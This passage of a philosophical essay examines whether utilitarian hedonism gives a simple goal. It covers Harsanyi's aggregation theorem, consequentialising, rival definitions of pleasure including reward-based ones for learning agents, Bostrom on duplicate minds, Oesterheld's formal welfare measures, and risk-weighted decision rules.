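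Finally, Sidgwick asked how to distribute a given amount of happiness among a given number of people. He thought the utilitarian principle "seems to supply no answer", and that utilitarians must supplement it with a principle of just distribution. He chose equality, as the only rule that needs no special justification. This rule applies only when the options tie in total happiness, but he expected many apparent ties because our estimates of happiness are so rough.

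Sidgwick's discussion partly supports the utilitarian's reply. He got answers about animals and future people from few assumptions, but he needed an extra principle for distribution and a particular wording for population size. He also assumed that we should add up happiness across people. According to Greaves, the classical utilitarians said very little to justify this. Bentham simply told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects.

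### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered the missing argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto had by then rejected adding up people's utilities, arguing that nobody could measure or compare them. As a replacement, Abram Bergson had proposed a "social welfare function" that could take any mathematical form, depending on its author's ethical views. Harsanyi showed that a few assumptions rule out most of these forms.

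His theorem is about a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome. In Greaves's version, the theorem has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. A lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

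The axioms require, for example, that a ranking never goes in a circle. They also require that if tea is better than coffee, a coin toss between tea and water is better than a coin toss between coffee and water. If a ranking obeys the axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that better lotteries always have higher expected values. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If tea is exactly as good for Ann as a 70% chance of wine and a 30% chance of water, and we give wine a 1 and water a 0, then tea gets 0.7.

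The theorem concludes that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where each u is one person's utility, each a is a positive weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker third premise, that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. That is enough for the sum, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive.

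A small example shows why the premises lead to addition. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 0 or 1, and let V(1,0) be the overall value when Ann has 1 and Bob has 0. Compare two coin tosses:

- Toss A gives both of them 1 on heads and both of them 0 on tails.
- Toss B gives only Ann 1 on heads and only Bob 1 on tails.

Ann has a 50% chance of getting 1 in either toss, so the tosses are equally good for her, and the same is true of Bob. By the Pareto condition, the tosses are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking also follows expected value,

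½V(1,1) + ½V(0,0) = ½V(1,0) + ½V(0,1).

If we set V(0,0) to 0, this becomes V(1,1) = V(1,0) + V(0,1), so the value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each one.

An egalitarian can still object to adding up well-being by rejecting one of the theorem's premises. In the example, toss A always leaves Ann and Bob equal, and toss B always leaves them unequal. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself would prefer toss A, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. Philosophers and economists have also questioned the second premise. If Ann and Bob both need the only available kidney and have equal claims to it, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to just give it to Ann. But if giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, expected utility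 theory implies that tossing the coin is no better than either.

Still, the premises are short and many people find them plausible. Anyone who accepts them no longer has to assume aggregation separately, so the theorem supports the view that the eleven claims have a common source. But it doesn't support all of them. It doesn't imply hedonism, or that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and it assumes that there is one overall ranking for everyone.

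### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Ann's utilities could run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000 without changing how she ranks lotteries. If we use the larger scale and keep the weights the same, her interests count a thousand times as much. We can always choose scales that make every weight equal to one, but the choice of scales then determines how much each person's interests count. Greaves accepts this objection and agrees that Harsanyi's theorem establishes at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

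To say that the weights should be equal, we need a way to compare one person's gains with another's. Ann's utilities come only from the ranking of lotteries for Ann, and Bob's from the ranking for Bob, so we can't tell from the two rankings whether a gain for Ann is bigger than a gain for Bob. As Sinnott-Armstrong explains, we can find out which of two things a person wants more by asking what she would choose, but we can't use this method to find out whose preference is stronger when two people want different things. With a way to compare gains, equal weights are easy to specify, but without one we would have to settle 999,999 ratios between the weights for a population of a million. Utilitarians have proposed many ways to make this comparison and still disagree about them.

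Harsanyi also argued for equal treatment by imagining an observer who has to choose between societies without knowing who she will be, with the same chance of being each person. If she follows expected utility theory, she maximises average utility, and the equal chances give each person the same weight. But she also has to compare Ann's life with Bob's, so the argument assumes a common scale. It also depends on the decision rule, because John Rawls argued that people in this position would choose the society whose worst-off members do best.

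The theorem also takes the list of people as given. It applies equally to the citizens of one country, all humans, or all humans and mice. It doesn't determine how many people there should be, because it assumes the same population in every outcome. In a population of n people, the average is the total divided by n, and the critical-level sum is the total minus n times the critical level. If n never changes, the total, average and critical-level views all rank outcomes the same way, so all three fit the theorem. Harsanyi's premises therefore leave open the questions about animals and population size that Sidgwick asked decades earlier.

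### Whether the utilities measure well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different problem. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we get from rankings of lotteries and which may not be proportional to well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument.

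Suppose that well-being has its own scale, and that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. A well-being of 25 for certain is then exactly as good for someone as a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 0, since both have an expected utility of 5. Now compare two outcomes for a pair of people:

| | Well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
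| Unequal outcome | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal outcome, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being favours the unequal one. The sum gives more weight to gains for the worse off, even though all three premises of the theorem hold.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to accept the utilitarian formula while using terminology that disguised it. Sen thought his own numbers for well-being came from introspection, and saw no reason they had to match anyone's choices between lotteries. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other grounds, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing settled whether the difference between two lives was twice the difference between two others. If so, there was no independent scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. He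 proposed a way to make the word precise and showed that, on this meaning, the good is a sum. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she is more tentative about her claim that the word was indeterminate.

This is a good reply for someone who thinks of well-being as whatever is better for a person. It's less helpful to a hedonist like Sidgwick, who assumed that every pleasure has a definite intensity. If so, the amount of pleasure in a life is a fact about experience, separate from how good various gambles would be, and the hedonist needs a reason to think that the scale of pleasure matches the scale based on gambles. Whether Sen or Greaves is right, utilitarians have one more choice to make. On Sen's view, a full theory has to say how utility relates to well-being, while on Greaves's view, the original theory was incomplete and Harsanyi completed it by choosing one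 of several possible scales.

### Writing other moral theories as consequentialism

However we answer these questions, the instruction to bring about the best outcome stays the same. Nearly any moral view can be written in this form, so the instruction's shortness doesn't count in utilitarianism's favour. Philosophers call rewriting a view this way "consequentialising" it. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act a theory considers relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence.

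The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a consequentialist version of the theory that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wants us to follow the Ten Commandments. This version ranks one outcome above another if the agent breaks a commandment only in the second, and requires people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. Both theories count the same acts as right, but they explain why differently.

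Some views need a more unusual ranking. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep his promise, but two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking, so that in Abe's ranking his own broken promise is worse than two broken by others.

Douglas Portmore's *Consequentialism* shows how changes of this kind accumulate. He starts with hedonistic act-utilitarianism, which he calls perhaps the simplest version of the traditional theory. He imagines that a drug made from all of his blood would give one unit of well-being to each of 8,000,000,001 people, and that he would lose 8,000,000,000 units by dying. Since this is a net gain of one unit, the simple theory requires him to die. To avoid this result, he considers a theory with two rankings,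 one by the well-being of everyone except the agent and one by everyone's well-being with the agent's own multiplied by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative does better on both. Refusing to die is now permissible, because his loss counts as 80 billion units on the second ranking. But a multiplier of 1.01 would also permit him to refuse, so the example gives no reason to choose ten. The new theory fits common opinion better than the simple one, but it needs a second ranking and an arbitrary number.

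It's controversial whether this method works for every moral view. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Portmore and Martin Peterson among those who think that we can consequentialise any plausible theory. Brown disagrees. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better world. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

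- **Agent neutrality:** with the same worlds to choose from, the same choices are right for everyone.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is never right when x is available.

A rule that forbids killing even to prevent more killings breaks the first condition, because it gives each person a different aim. A theory with absolute rights breaks the second if people sometimes can't avoid violating a right.

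Brown's example for dominance is a theory that counts an act as right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace 120 with 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are right. No single ranking can explain this, since 100 would have to be better than 80 in the first case and equally good in the second. Sinnott-Armstrong counts theories like this one as consequentialist, so part of the disagreement is about how to define consequentialism.

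In reply to Brown's point about dilemmas, Dreier says that theories which allow them aren't plausible anyway. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that a consequentialist can accept constraints such as the one against killing without giving each agent a separate ranking. But *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's resist the method.

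Who is right doesn't matter much for the question of complexity, because even Brown's strict definition allows any complete ranking of worlds, however strange. There are 1,000! ways to rank 1,000 outcomes without ties, and given a list of the outcomes, specifying a typical ranking takes about 8,500 bits. Each ranking defines a different consequentialist theory, but the instruction "bring about the best outcome" is equally short in all of them. According to *Consequentializing*, we can similarly turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. The instruction "respect humanity" is just as short, but we still have to specify the ranking by pleasure in both versions.

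## What counts as pleasure, and how to count it

To rank outcomes by pleasure, a pleasure maximiser has to identify the pleasure in each one. People recognise pleasure in each other by asking, watching faces and comparing what they see with their own experience. A machine that could rearrange all the matter within its reach would also have to judge whether computers, unfamiliar brains and things nobody has built yet feel pleasure, and it might have only a description of their parts to go on. Its goal is simple only if a short definition of pleasure works for all of these.

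### What pleasure is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes a "simple picture" on which pleasure is a single feature of experience, and experiences are good and attractive to the extent that they have it. If this is right, the hedonist has only one thing to define. The usual objection, called the heterogeneity problem, is that lying in a hot tub, finishing a crossword and receiving an ovation are all pleasures but don't seem to have any feeling in common. Sidgwick looked for a common feeling in his own pleasures and couldn't find one. He concluded that pleasures are alike in that the person having them can apprehend them as desirable. A machine using his definition would need an account of what it is to find something desirable before it could identify pleasures.

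*From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural‐Kind Approach to Pleasure* (2023), by Antonin Broi, discusses how others have responded. Some insist that pleasures do share a felt quality. Roger Crisp compares it to colour. Red and blue look very different but are both colours, and two pleasures could likewise feel very different while both feeling good. Another comparison is with loudness, which every sound has to some degree, whatever else it is like.

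Other philosophers think that pleasures have nothing in common except people's attitudes to them. For Fred Feldman, pleasure is the attitude of being pleased about something, and no feeling is essential to it. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) instead defines a sensory pleasure as a sensation that the person having it wants for its own sake. Wanting it for another reason is not enough. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful.

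His approach also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting a sensation is clearly the opposite of wanting not to have it. By contrast, it's unclear how two felt qualities could be opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, for example, are different sensations, but neither is the opposite of the other.

These theories agree about most ordinary pleasures, but they could lead a maximiser to build very different worlds. If pleasure is a felt quality, the maximiser would look for whatever produces the most intense good feeling. If pleasure is an attitude, it might create minds that are delighted about something but feel nothing. Heathwood reports being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series without having any pleasant sensations. If pleasure is a sensation that someone wants for its own sake, even a faint hum would be enough if the mind hearing it wanted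 it strongly enough.

Each of these theories explains pleasure using another mental term, such as "feeling good", "being pleased" or "desire", so choosing one doesn't finish the definition. Heathwood takes desire as primitive, and describes desiring something as giving it a mental thumbs-up. A program that starts from particles would also need to define "sensation" and "desire", and those definitions would probably make up most of the theory's length.

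### The scale of pleasure and pain

The maximiser also needs the common scale for pleasure and pain that Sidgwick assumed. Heathwood thinks a desire theory can provide one, because wanting something and wanting to avoid something are directly comparable. If someone wants one sensation exactly as much as she wants to avoid another, the two cancel out.

A felt-quality theorist needs another way to find the exchange rate between pleasure and pain. Suppose a world contains 100 units of pleasure and 30 units of pain. Its balance is 70 if each unit of pain cancels one unit of pleasure, but −20 if each cancels four, so the rate determines whether the world is good or bad. Desire theorists don't entirely avoid this choice, since someone could agree that a pain and a pleasure are equally strong and still think it more important to prevent the pain.

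Time raises a similar problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether the duration of an experience depends on objective time or on how long it seems to last. If a computer runs a simulated mind 1,000 times as fast as a brain and gives it a minute of bliss by the clock, the mind has had one minute of pleasure by the first measure and nearly 17 hours by the second. A maximiser that counts experienced time would put a lot of effort into making computers faster.

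### Whether a larger number is more pleasure

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as possible. A very short definition of pleasure is the number in the program's reward register, the piece of memory that holds its latest reward. The 2011 comment about the many dimensions of consequentialism asked whether storing a bigger number there could make a being ten times more valuable. If it could, the easiest way to make pleasure would be to add digits. A thousand programs with one-bit registers could hold a total reward of at most 1,000, while one program with a 1,000-bit register could hold a reward of about 10³⁰¹.

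One reason to think the size of the number doesn't matter is that it needn't affect anything the program does. A program that prefers a reward of 2 to a reward of 1 will make the same choice between 20 and 10. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, similarly point out that adding the same amount to every reward changes the total an agent collects but not which of its actions are best. They still identify pleasure with reward, but they distinguish it from happiness, which they define as

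happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and V is its estimate of the total reward still to come, before and after the latest information. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning programs already use it to correct their estimates.

In one of their examples, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink is worth 1 and the announcement lowers her estimate of her future's value from 100 to 10. If γ is 0.9, her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 100 = −90, so she is unhappy despite the drink.

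This definition is short, but a hedonist would probably find some of its results hard to accept. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good its world is. They also note that an agent with a low enough fixed estimate is happy at every step, although it wouldn't take any sensible actions. With γ set to 0.5, three agents that receive the same reward at every step illustrate both results:

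| Agent | Reward per step | Estimate of future reward | Happiness per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its rewards are small | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Knows its rewards are huge | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Stuck with a gloomy estimate | 1 | −2,000,000 | 1,000,001 |

A maximiser of happiness in this sense could build agents like the third one and make their estimates as negative as memory allows. The earlier problem of storing large numbers in registers as rewards therefore also arises with expectations.

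Daswani and Leike's formula also lacks the common scale that a utilitarian needs to add up different agents' happiness. Once an agent has adjusted its estimates, adding a constant to all its rewards doesn't affect its happiness, but multiplying them all by ten makes its happiness ten times larger. Daswani and Leike accept that we can therefore use the formula to determine whether an agent is happy, but not which of two agents is happier. They suggest that one agent could judge another's situation by its own expectations, but then each could conclude that the other is happier.

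Human data don't favour their definition over the simpler one either. Daswani and Leike used data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly reported how happy they were. The average correlation between reported happiness and the formula's predictions was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that treats happiness as just accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive because the expected rewards were close to zero and the two models made similar predictions.

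We could fix the scale by measuring each agent against its own limits. *Happiness Pursuit* (2017), which trained agents to play the video game Pong, defines an agent's happiness as a quotient that takes into account the highest and lowest values the agent can obtain. If we count a reward as a fraction of the range from lowest to highest, multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the agent's happiness. But by this measure, a device whose reward can only be 0 or 1, and is always 1, has the highest possible happiness, and a maximiser would need very little material to build one.

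### How much of a mind pleasure needs

Most people would say that such a device feels nothing, because it is so simple. Another question in the 2011 comment is what happens to the value of a complex artificial mind if someone gradually strips out its intelligence, memory and other abilities. A strict hedonist should say that these abilities have no value of their own, and that losing them matters only if it reduces the mind's pleasure. But pleasure may depend on some of them.

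The philosopher Bennett Helm holds that feeling pleasure or pain depends on having a large pattern of other concerns. On his view, bodily pain partly consists in caring about one's body, so a mind without that concern couldn't feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that newborn babies haven't formed such patterns and dying people may have lost them, but they still seem to feel pleasure and pain. This is a good reason to think that pleasure requires a less complex mind than Helm thinks, though even a newborn's brain is far more complex than a small learning program.

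An intelligent mind may also lack conscious experience. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre discusses whether a computer mind that is self-conscious and sophisticated but has no experiences would have any moral status. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a feeling would presumably say it has none, while someone who follows Feldman might count its attitudes as pleasures.

If value fades gradually as a mind loses its abilities, the rate matters a great deal to a maximiser. Suppose that a full mind costs 1,000 units of hardware and a stripped-down one costs a single unit:

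- If the stripped-down mind has just as much pleasure, the maximiser should build 1,000 of them instead of one full mind, and gets 1,000 times the value.
- If pleasure is proportional to hardware, it makes no difference which it builds.
- If pleasure is proportional to the square of the hardware, each stripped-down mind is worth a millionth of a full one. A thousand of them are worth a thousandth of a full mind, so the maximiser should build full minds.

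The answer determines whether the world ends up with rich minds or billions of trivial ones, but it takes only a few bits to write down. The hard part is measuring how much mind is left, because the amount of hardware is clearly a poor measure. A large computer that only adds up invoices has plenty of hardware.

### Identical copies

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. Under Duplication, a million identical copies of a blissful mind contain a million times as much pleasure as under Unification.

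Bostrom gives several arguments for Duplication. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain wouldn't add any pain, so hedonists would have no objection to it. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. And if the universe is infinite, which he thinks is quite likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause or prevent any pain.

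Unification would also make it difficult to learn from experience in an infinite universe. Some observers will mistakenly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. Normally we can assume that such mistakes are rare. But if Unification is true, each possible experience exists exactly once, however many people have it, so the experience of reading 3.1 would be as common as the experience of reading 2.7.

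The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by Arnold Zuboff, who imagines swapping two identical brains piece by piece until they have changed places. If you were one of the brains at the start, at no point did you move from one place to the other, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been in both places all along. Bostrom replies that, whatever this implies about personal identity, there could be two streams of experience throughout.

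In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a participant called Bruno dismissed Bostrom's argument about the infinite universe as "wishful thinking". He thought ethics could survive even if all experiences occur, because some histories are rarer than others. Inferring how many experiences exist from how inconvenient the alternative would be does seem odd, but Bostrom suggests that the question may get part of its meaning from these ethical and epistemological implications. If so, brain science alone can't settle it, and a hedonist's rule to "count each experience once" is incomplete until she chooses one of the two views.

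The choice may affect what a maximiser builds less than the millionfold difference suggests. Under Unification, the maximiser could make every copy slightly different so that each one counts. Twenty noticeable yes-or-no details, such as whether a dreamer hears a bell, allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different experiences. The best worlds by each standard could therefore look much the same, even though the two views disagree enormously about a world of perfect copies.

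Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a copper-wired computer running a program that produces a conscious mind. Someone splits each wire lengthwise, puts insulation between the halves and pulls them apart, leaving two computers running the same program. Moving halves that are already insulated can't create a mind, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. From then on, each computer would run differently from the other if its inputs changed. But insulation can leak, and the two computers would then be only partly independent.

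The problem also arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each operation has a 99% chance of giving the right output. The chance that 1,000 operations in a row go right is about 1 in 23,000, and if they do, the computer passes through the same states as a reliable one would. Bostrom thinks the experience clearly occurs if the parts are almost perfect, and doesn't occur if their outputs are completely random. He finds it implausible that the experience would vanish abruptly at some exact level of reliability in between.

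Bostrom concludes that there can be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. A pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 units without feeling any different to the person who has it. In his view, there is then less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain instead of two. Someone could reply that it's indeterminate whether an unreliable computer has the experience. Bostrom answers that we could then adopt fractional numbers to make our concept of a mind more precise.

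A hedonist who accepts this needs a rule for converting reliability into quantity. Suppose that parts with a 50% chance of being right produce no experience and perfect parts produce all of it. If the quantity rises in a straight line between these points, parts that are 90% reliable produce 0.8 of the full experience, so a million copies count as 800,000 minds. If the rule squares that 0.8, they count as 640,000. Bostrom's argument supports a smooth curve of some kind but doesn't settle which of these is right. Duplication and Unification also both need an account of when a physical system runs a particular program, and this could easily take much longer to state than the choice between the two views.

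### Writing the definition out in full

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Caspar Oesterheld (2015) tries to define utilitarian value in purely physical terms. He uses a cellular automaton, a simple model world made of cells that change state at each time step according to a fixed rule. The model doesn't specify which things are agents or what they want. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, a preference utilitarian has to decide which things count as agents, how to weigh them, and how strong their preferences are. On the first question, Oesterheld treats every pattern on any finite set of cells as a possible agent, and calls each such pattern a structure.

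He then estimates what each structure wants. For a structure s and a possible utility function u, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would have chosen to put this structure there, and P(s) makes the probabilities for all the possible goals add up to one. The welfare of the structure is

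U(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h),

where h is the entire history of the world and the sum covers all possible utility functions. The value of the world is the sum of U(s) over every structure at every time. Oesterheld hopes that meaningless structures, such as a patch of random cells, will mostly get utility functions that give every history the same score and so make no difference to any comparison.

For example, suppose a structure could want only light or darkness, and both goals are equally plausible in advance. Someone who wanted light would have chosen the structure with probability 0.08, and someone who wanted darkness with probability 0.02, so there is an 80% chance that it wants light. If the world's history scores 10 for light and 5 for darkness, the structure's welfare is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. But if we had started out thinking darkness was nine times as plausible as light, the chance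 that it wants light would be 31%, and its welfare would be about 6.5.

Anyone who uses the formula has to make several choices of this kind:

- **How plausible each goal is in advance.** Oesterheld suggests a rule that favours utility functions with short programs, but this depends on the programming language.
- **What a rational agent would choose.** This requires a decision theory, and philosophers disagree about which one is right.
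- **The scale of each utility function.** As in Harsanyi's theorem, the scales are arbitrary but affect how much each set of preferences counts.
- **The order of the sums.** In an infinite world, adding the same terms in a different order can give a different total.

Counting every set of cells also brings back the problem of copies. Suppose a mind occupies 100 cells and its goals are still recognisable if we ignore any ten of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten, and each leaves a slightly different structure that the formula also counts. Larger minds would have vastly more of these near-copies, so they might dominate the total. Oesterheld has a different worry, that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate it.

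The formula fits on one line, but that doesn't show that a complete utilitarian theory could be short. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, and Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula is incomputable, so no program can work out its value in general. A program that approximates the formula by stopping after a fixed number of steps might be short, but nobody has shown that utilitarians could accept its ranking of worlds.

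Three years later he adapted the formula to hedonism. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, which hasn't been through peer review, takes happiness to be the belief that one's preferences are satisfied. In place of u(h), the score of the actual history, the new formula has E[u(h) | s], the score we would expect from the structure alone:

H(s) = Σ P(u | s) × E[u(h) | s].

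His example is Anna, who mainly wants to preserve the environment. She has read about it, talked to experts and visited the Arctic, and her brain stores what she learned. If this information suggests that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts her as unhappy. If all her sources had lied and the environment was doing well, her preferences would be satisfied, but she would still be unhappy.

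Oesterheld explains why this isn't yet a satisfactory definition. A brain contains a lot of information that its owner can't use, so an ideal observer could infer things from Anna's brain that Anna doesn't believe. People also reason badly from what they do know. Suppose Bob's information implies a 0.01% chance that he will die in a car crash next year, but he thinks he is an unusually good driver and puts the chance at 0.0001%. He is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although winning the lottery seems to make people much happier at first than later. Correcting for this would mean comparing Anna now with Anna last year, which requires a way to tell which earlier structure was Anna.

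Each of these repairs would add to the definition, and even a repaired version would define happiness as a kind of belief. Hedonists who think pleasure is a feeling would still need a definition of that feeling.

### Short definitions and acceptable ones

It is therefore hard to show that hedonism is simple. A short definition of pleasure, such as the number in a reward register or Daswani and Leike's formula, would give a machine a simple goal. But a machine that maximised it would fill the universe with tiny programs that hold enormous numbers, and few hedonists would want that. A definition that rules out such cases may need much of the detail that the hedonist hoped to avoid.

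If a hedonist objects to the tiny programs because she thinks they feel nothing, her definition has to describe what produces feelings. This could take a great many bits, but it would still be a definition of pleasure. If she thinks they do feel pleasure, but that it's worthless without memories, plans or friends, she values these other things too and has given up hedonism. So a definition that hedonists accept could be very long without including most of what people value. The dilemma makes it doubtful that a pleasure maximiser's goal would be simple, but doesn't show that it would be as complex as human values.

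A hedonist could also accept the tiny programs. If there were good evidence that they felt intense pleasure, a consistent hedonist should welcome a universe full of them.

Her most promising reply is that pleasure may be a natural kind, a group of things that share an underlying nature whether or not we can see it. Water looks very different in clouds, rivers and ice, but a chemist can define it in three characters, H₂O. Someone who tried to define water by listing everything it looks like would need many pages and wrongly conclude that water is complex. Broi's paper proposes that philosophers should investigate whether pleasure is a natural kind and, if so, what its underlying nature is.

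The heterogeneity problem is weaker evidence against a common feeling of pleasure than it might seem. Broi argues that introspection is a poor guide to the structure of pleasant experiences, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether their pleasures even seem to have something in common. We can't separate a strawberry's taste from its smell by introspection, for example, though its flavour contains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that focusing on a pleasure to examine it may weaken the brain's representation of it. So Sidgwick's failure to find a common feeling doesn't show that there isn't one. But the encyclopedia also says that new science could show that pleasure isn't a single kind.

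The hedonist's reply would gain support if researchers found one mechanism active in all pleasures, from food to crosswords, in both humans and other animals. Its strength should match how much pleasure people report, and switching it off should remove the pleasure but leave the rest of the experience intact. We would also need to describe it without mentioning neurons, or the definition would exclude machines just because of what they are made of. Finding that bodily and intellectual pleasures depend on unrelated mechanisms would count against the reply.

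A short definition of pleasure could still include the tiny programs. Daswani and Leike note that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is strongly connected to the temporal difference error in parts of the mammalian brain. If that error were what all pleasures have in common, the hedonist could define pleasure in one line, but small learning programs would also fit the definition. She would then have to accept that they feel pleasure or add to the definition whatever brains have that the programs lack.

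Goals other than pleasure have this kind of problem too. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even "maximise paperclips" is "radically underspecified". The instruction doesn't settle whether staples or C-clamps count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, too flimsy to use, or inside a computer simulation. It also doesn't settle whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't help much, because the machine could copy the sample's history or the dust on its surface.

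Petersen's examples show that it's hard to capture what people mean by "paperclip", but not that every paperclip maximiser has a complex goal. An engineer could specify a certain length of steel wire with three bends, and a machine that maximised the number of such objects would have a fairly simple goal. The specification might not match the ordinary meaning of "paperclip", but the machine would be just as good an example of a paperclip maximiser. A hedonist has less freedom, because she thinks that pleasure is what matters, so a convenient definition that picks out something else is wrong.

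Some ordinary words have short physical definitions. A diamond is roughly a crystal of carbon atoms in which each atom bonds to four others, and this covers diamonds of every size, including ones nobody has made yet. If pleasure has a definition like this, a pleasure maximiser could have a simple goal once someone finds it. If pleasure is more like "paperclip", it has no underlying nature to find, and hedonists will have to decide what counts as pleasure.

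## Risk, decision rules and infinite worlds

Suppose a hedonist has fully defined pleasure and can rank every possible outcome. She still can't tell what to do, because she rarely knows which outcome an act will have. If she ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking doesn't settle whether to take B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. So she needs a decision rule, which picks an option based on what she knows. And if the world is infinite, she may not be able to rank every outcome after all.

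### Weighing risks

The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Harsanyi's premises about lotteries already included a version of this rule. The philosopher Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises her case for a more general one, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight:

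REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is the utility of the next worst, and so on. p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for much less.

In Buchak's example, a man can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser joins it. With the risk function r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10, so he keeps his job. With r(p) = √p, which favours risk, it is worth 4.88.

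The rules can disagree much more strongly. Suppose a pleasure maximiser can create 1,000 units of pleasure for certain, or take a 0.1% chance of creating 2,000,000 units and otherwise create nothing:

| Rule | Certain option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 | 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 | Gamble |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1,000 | 0.001² × 2,000,000 = 2 | Certain option |

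Squaring the probability is equivalent to running the gamble twice and counting only the worse result. The chance of winning both times is one in a million. Two maximisers could agree about what pleasure is and how much of it each outcome contains, and still make opposite choices about this gamble.

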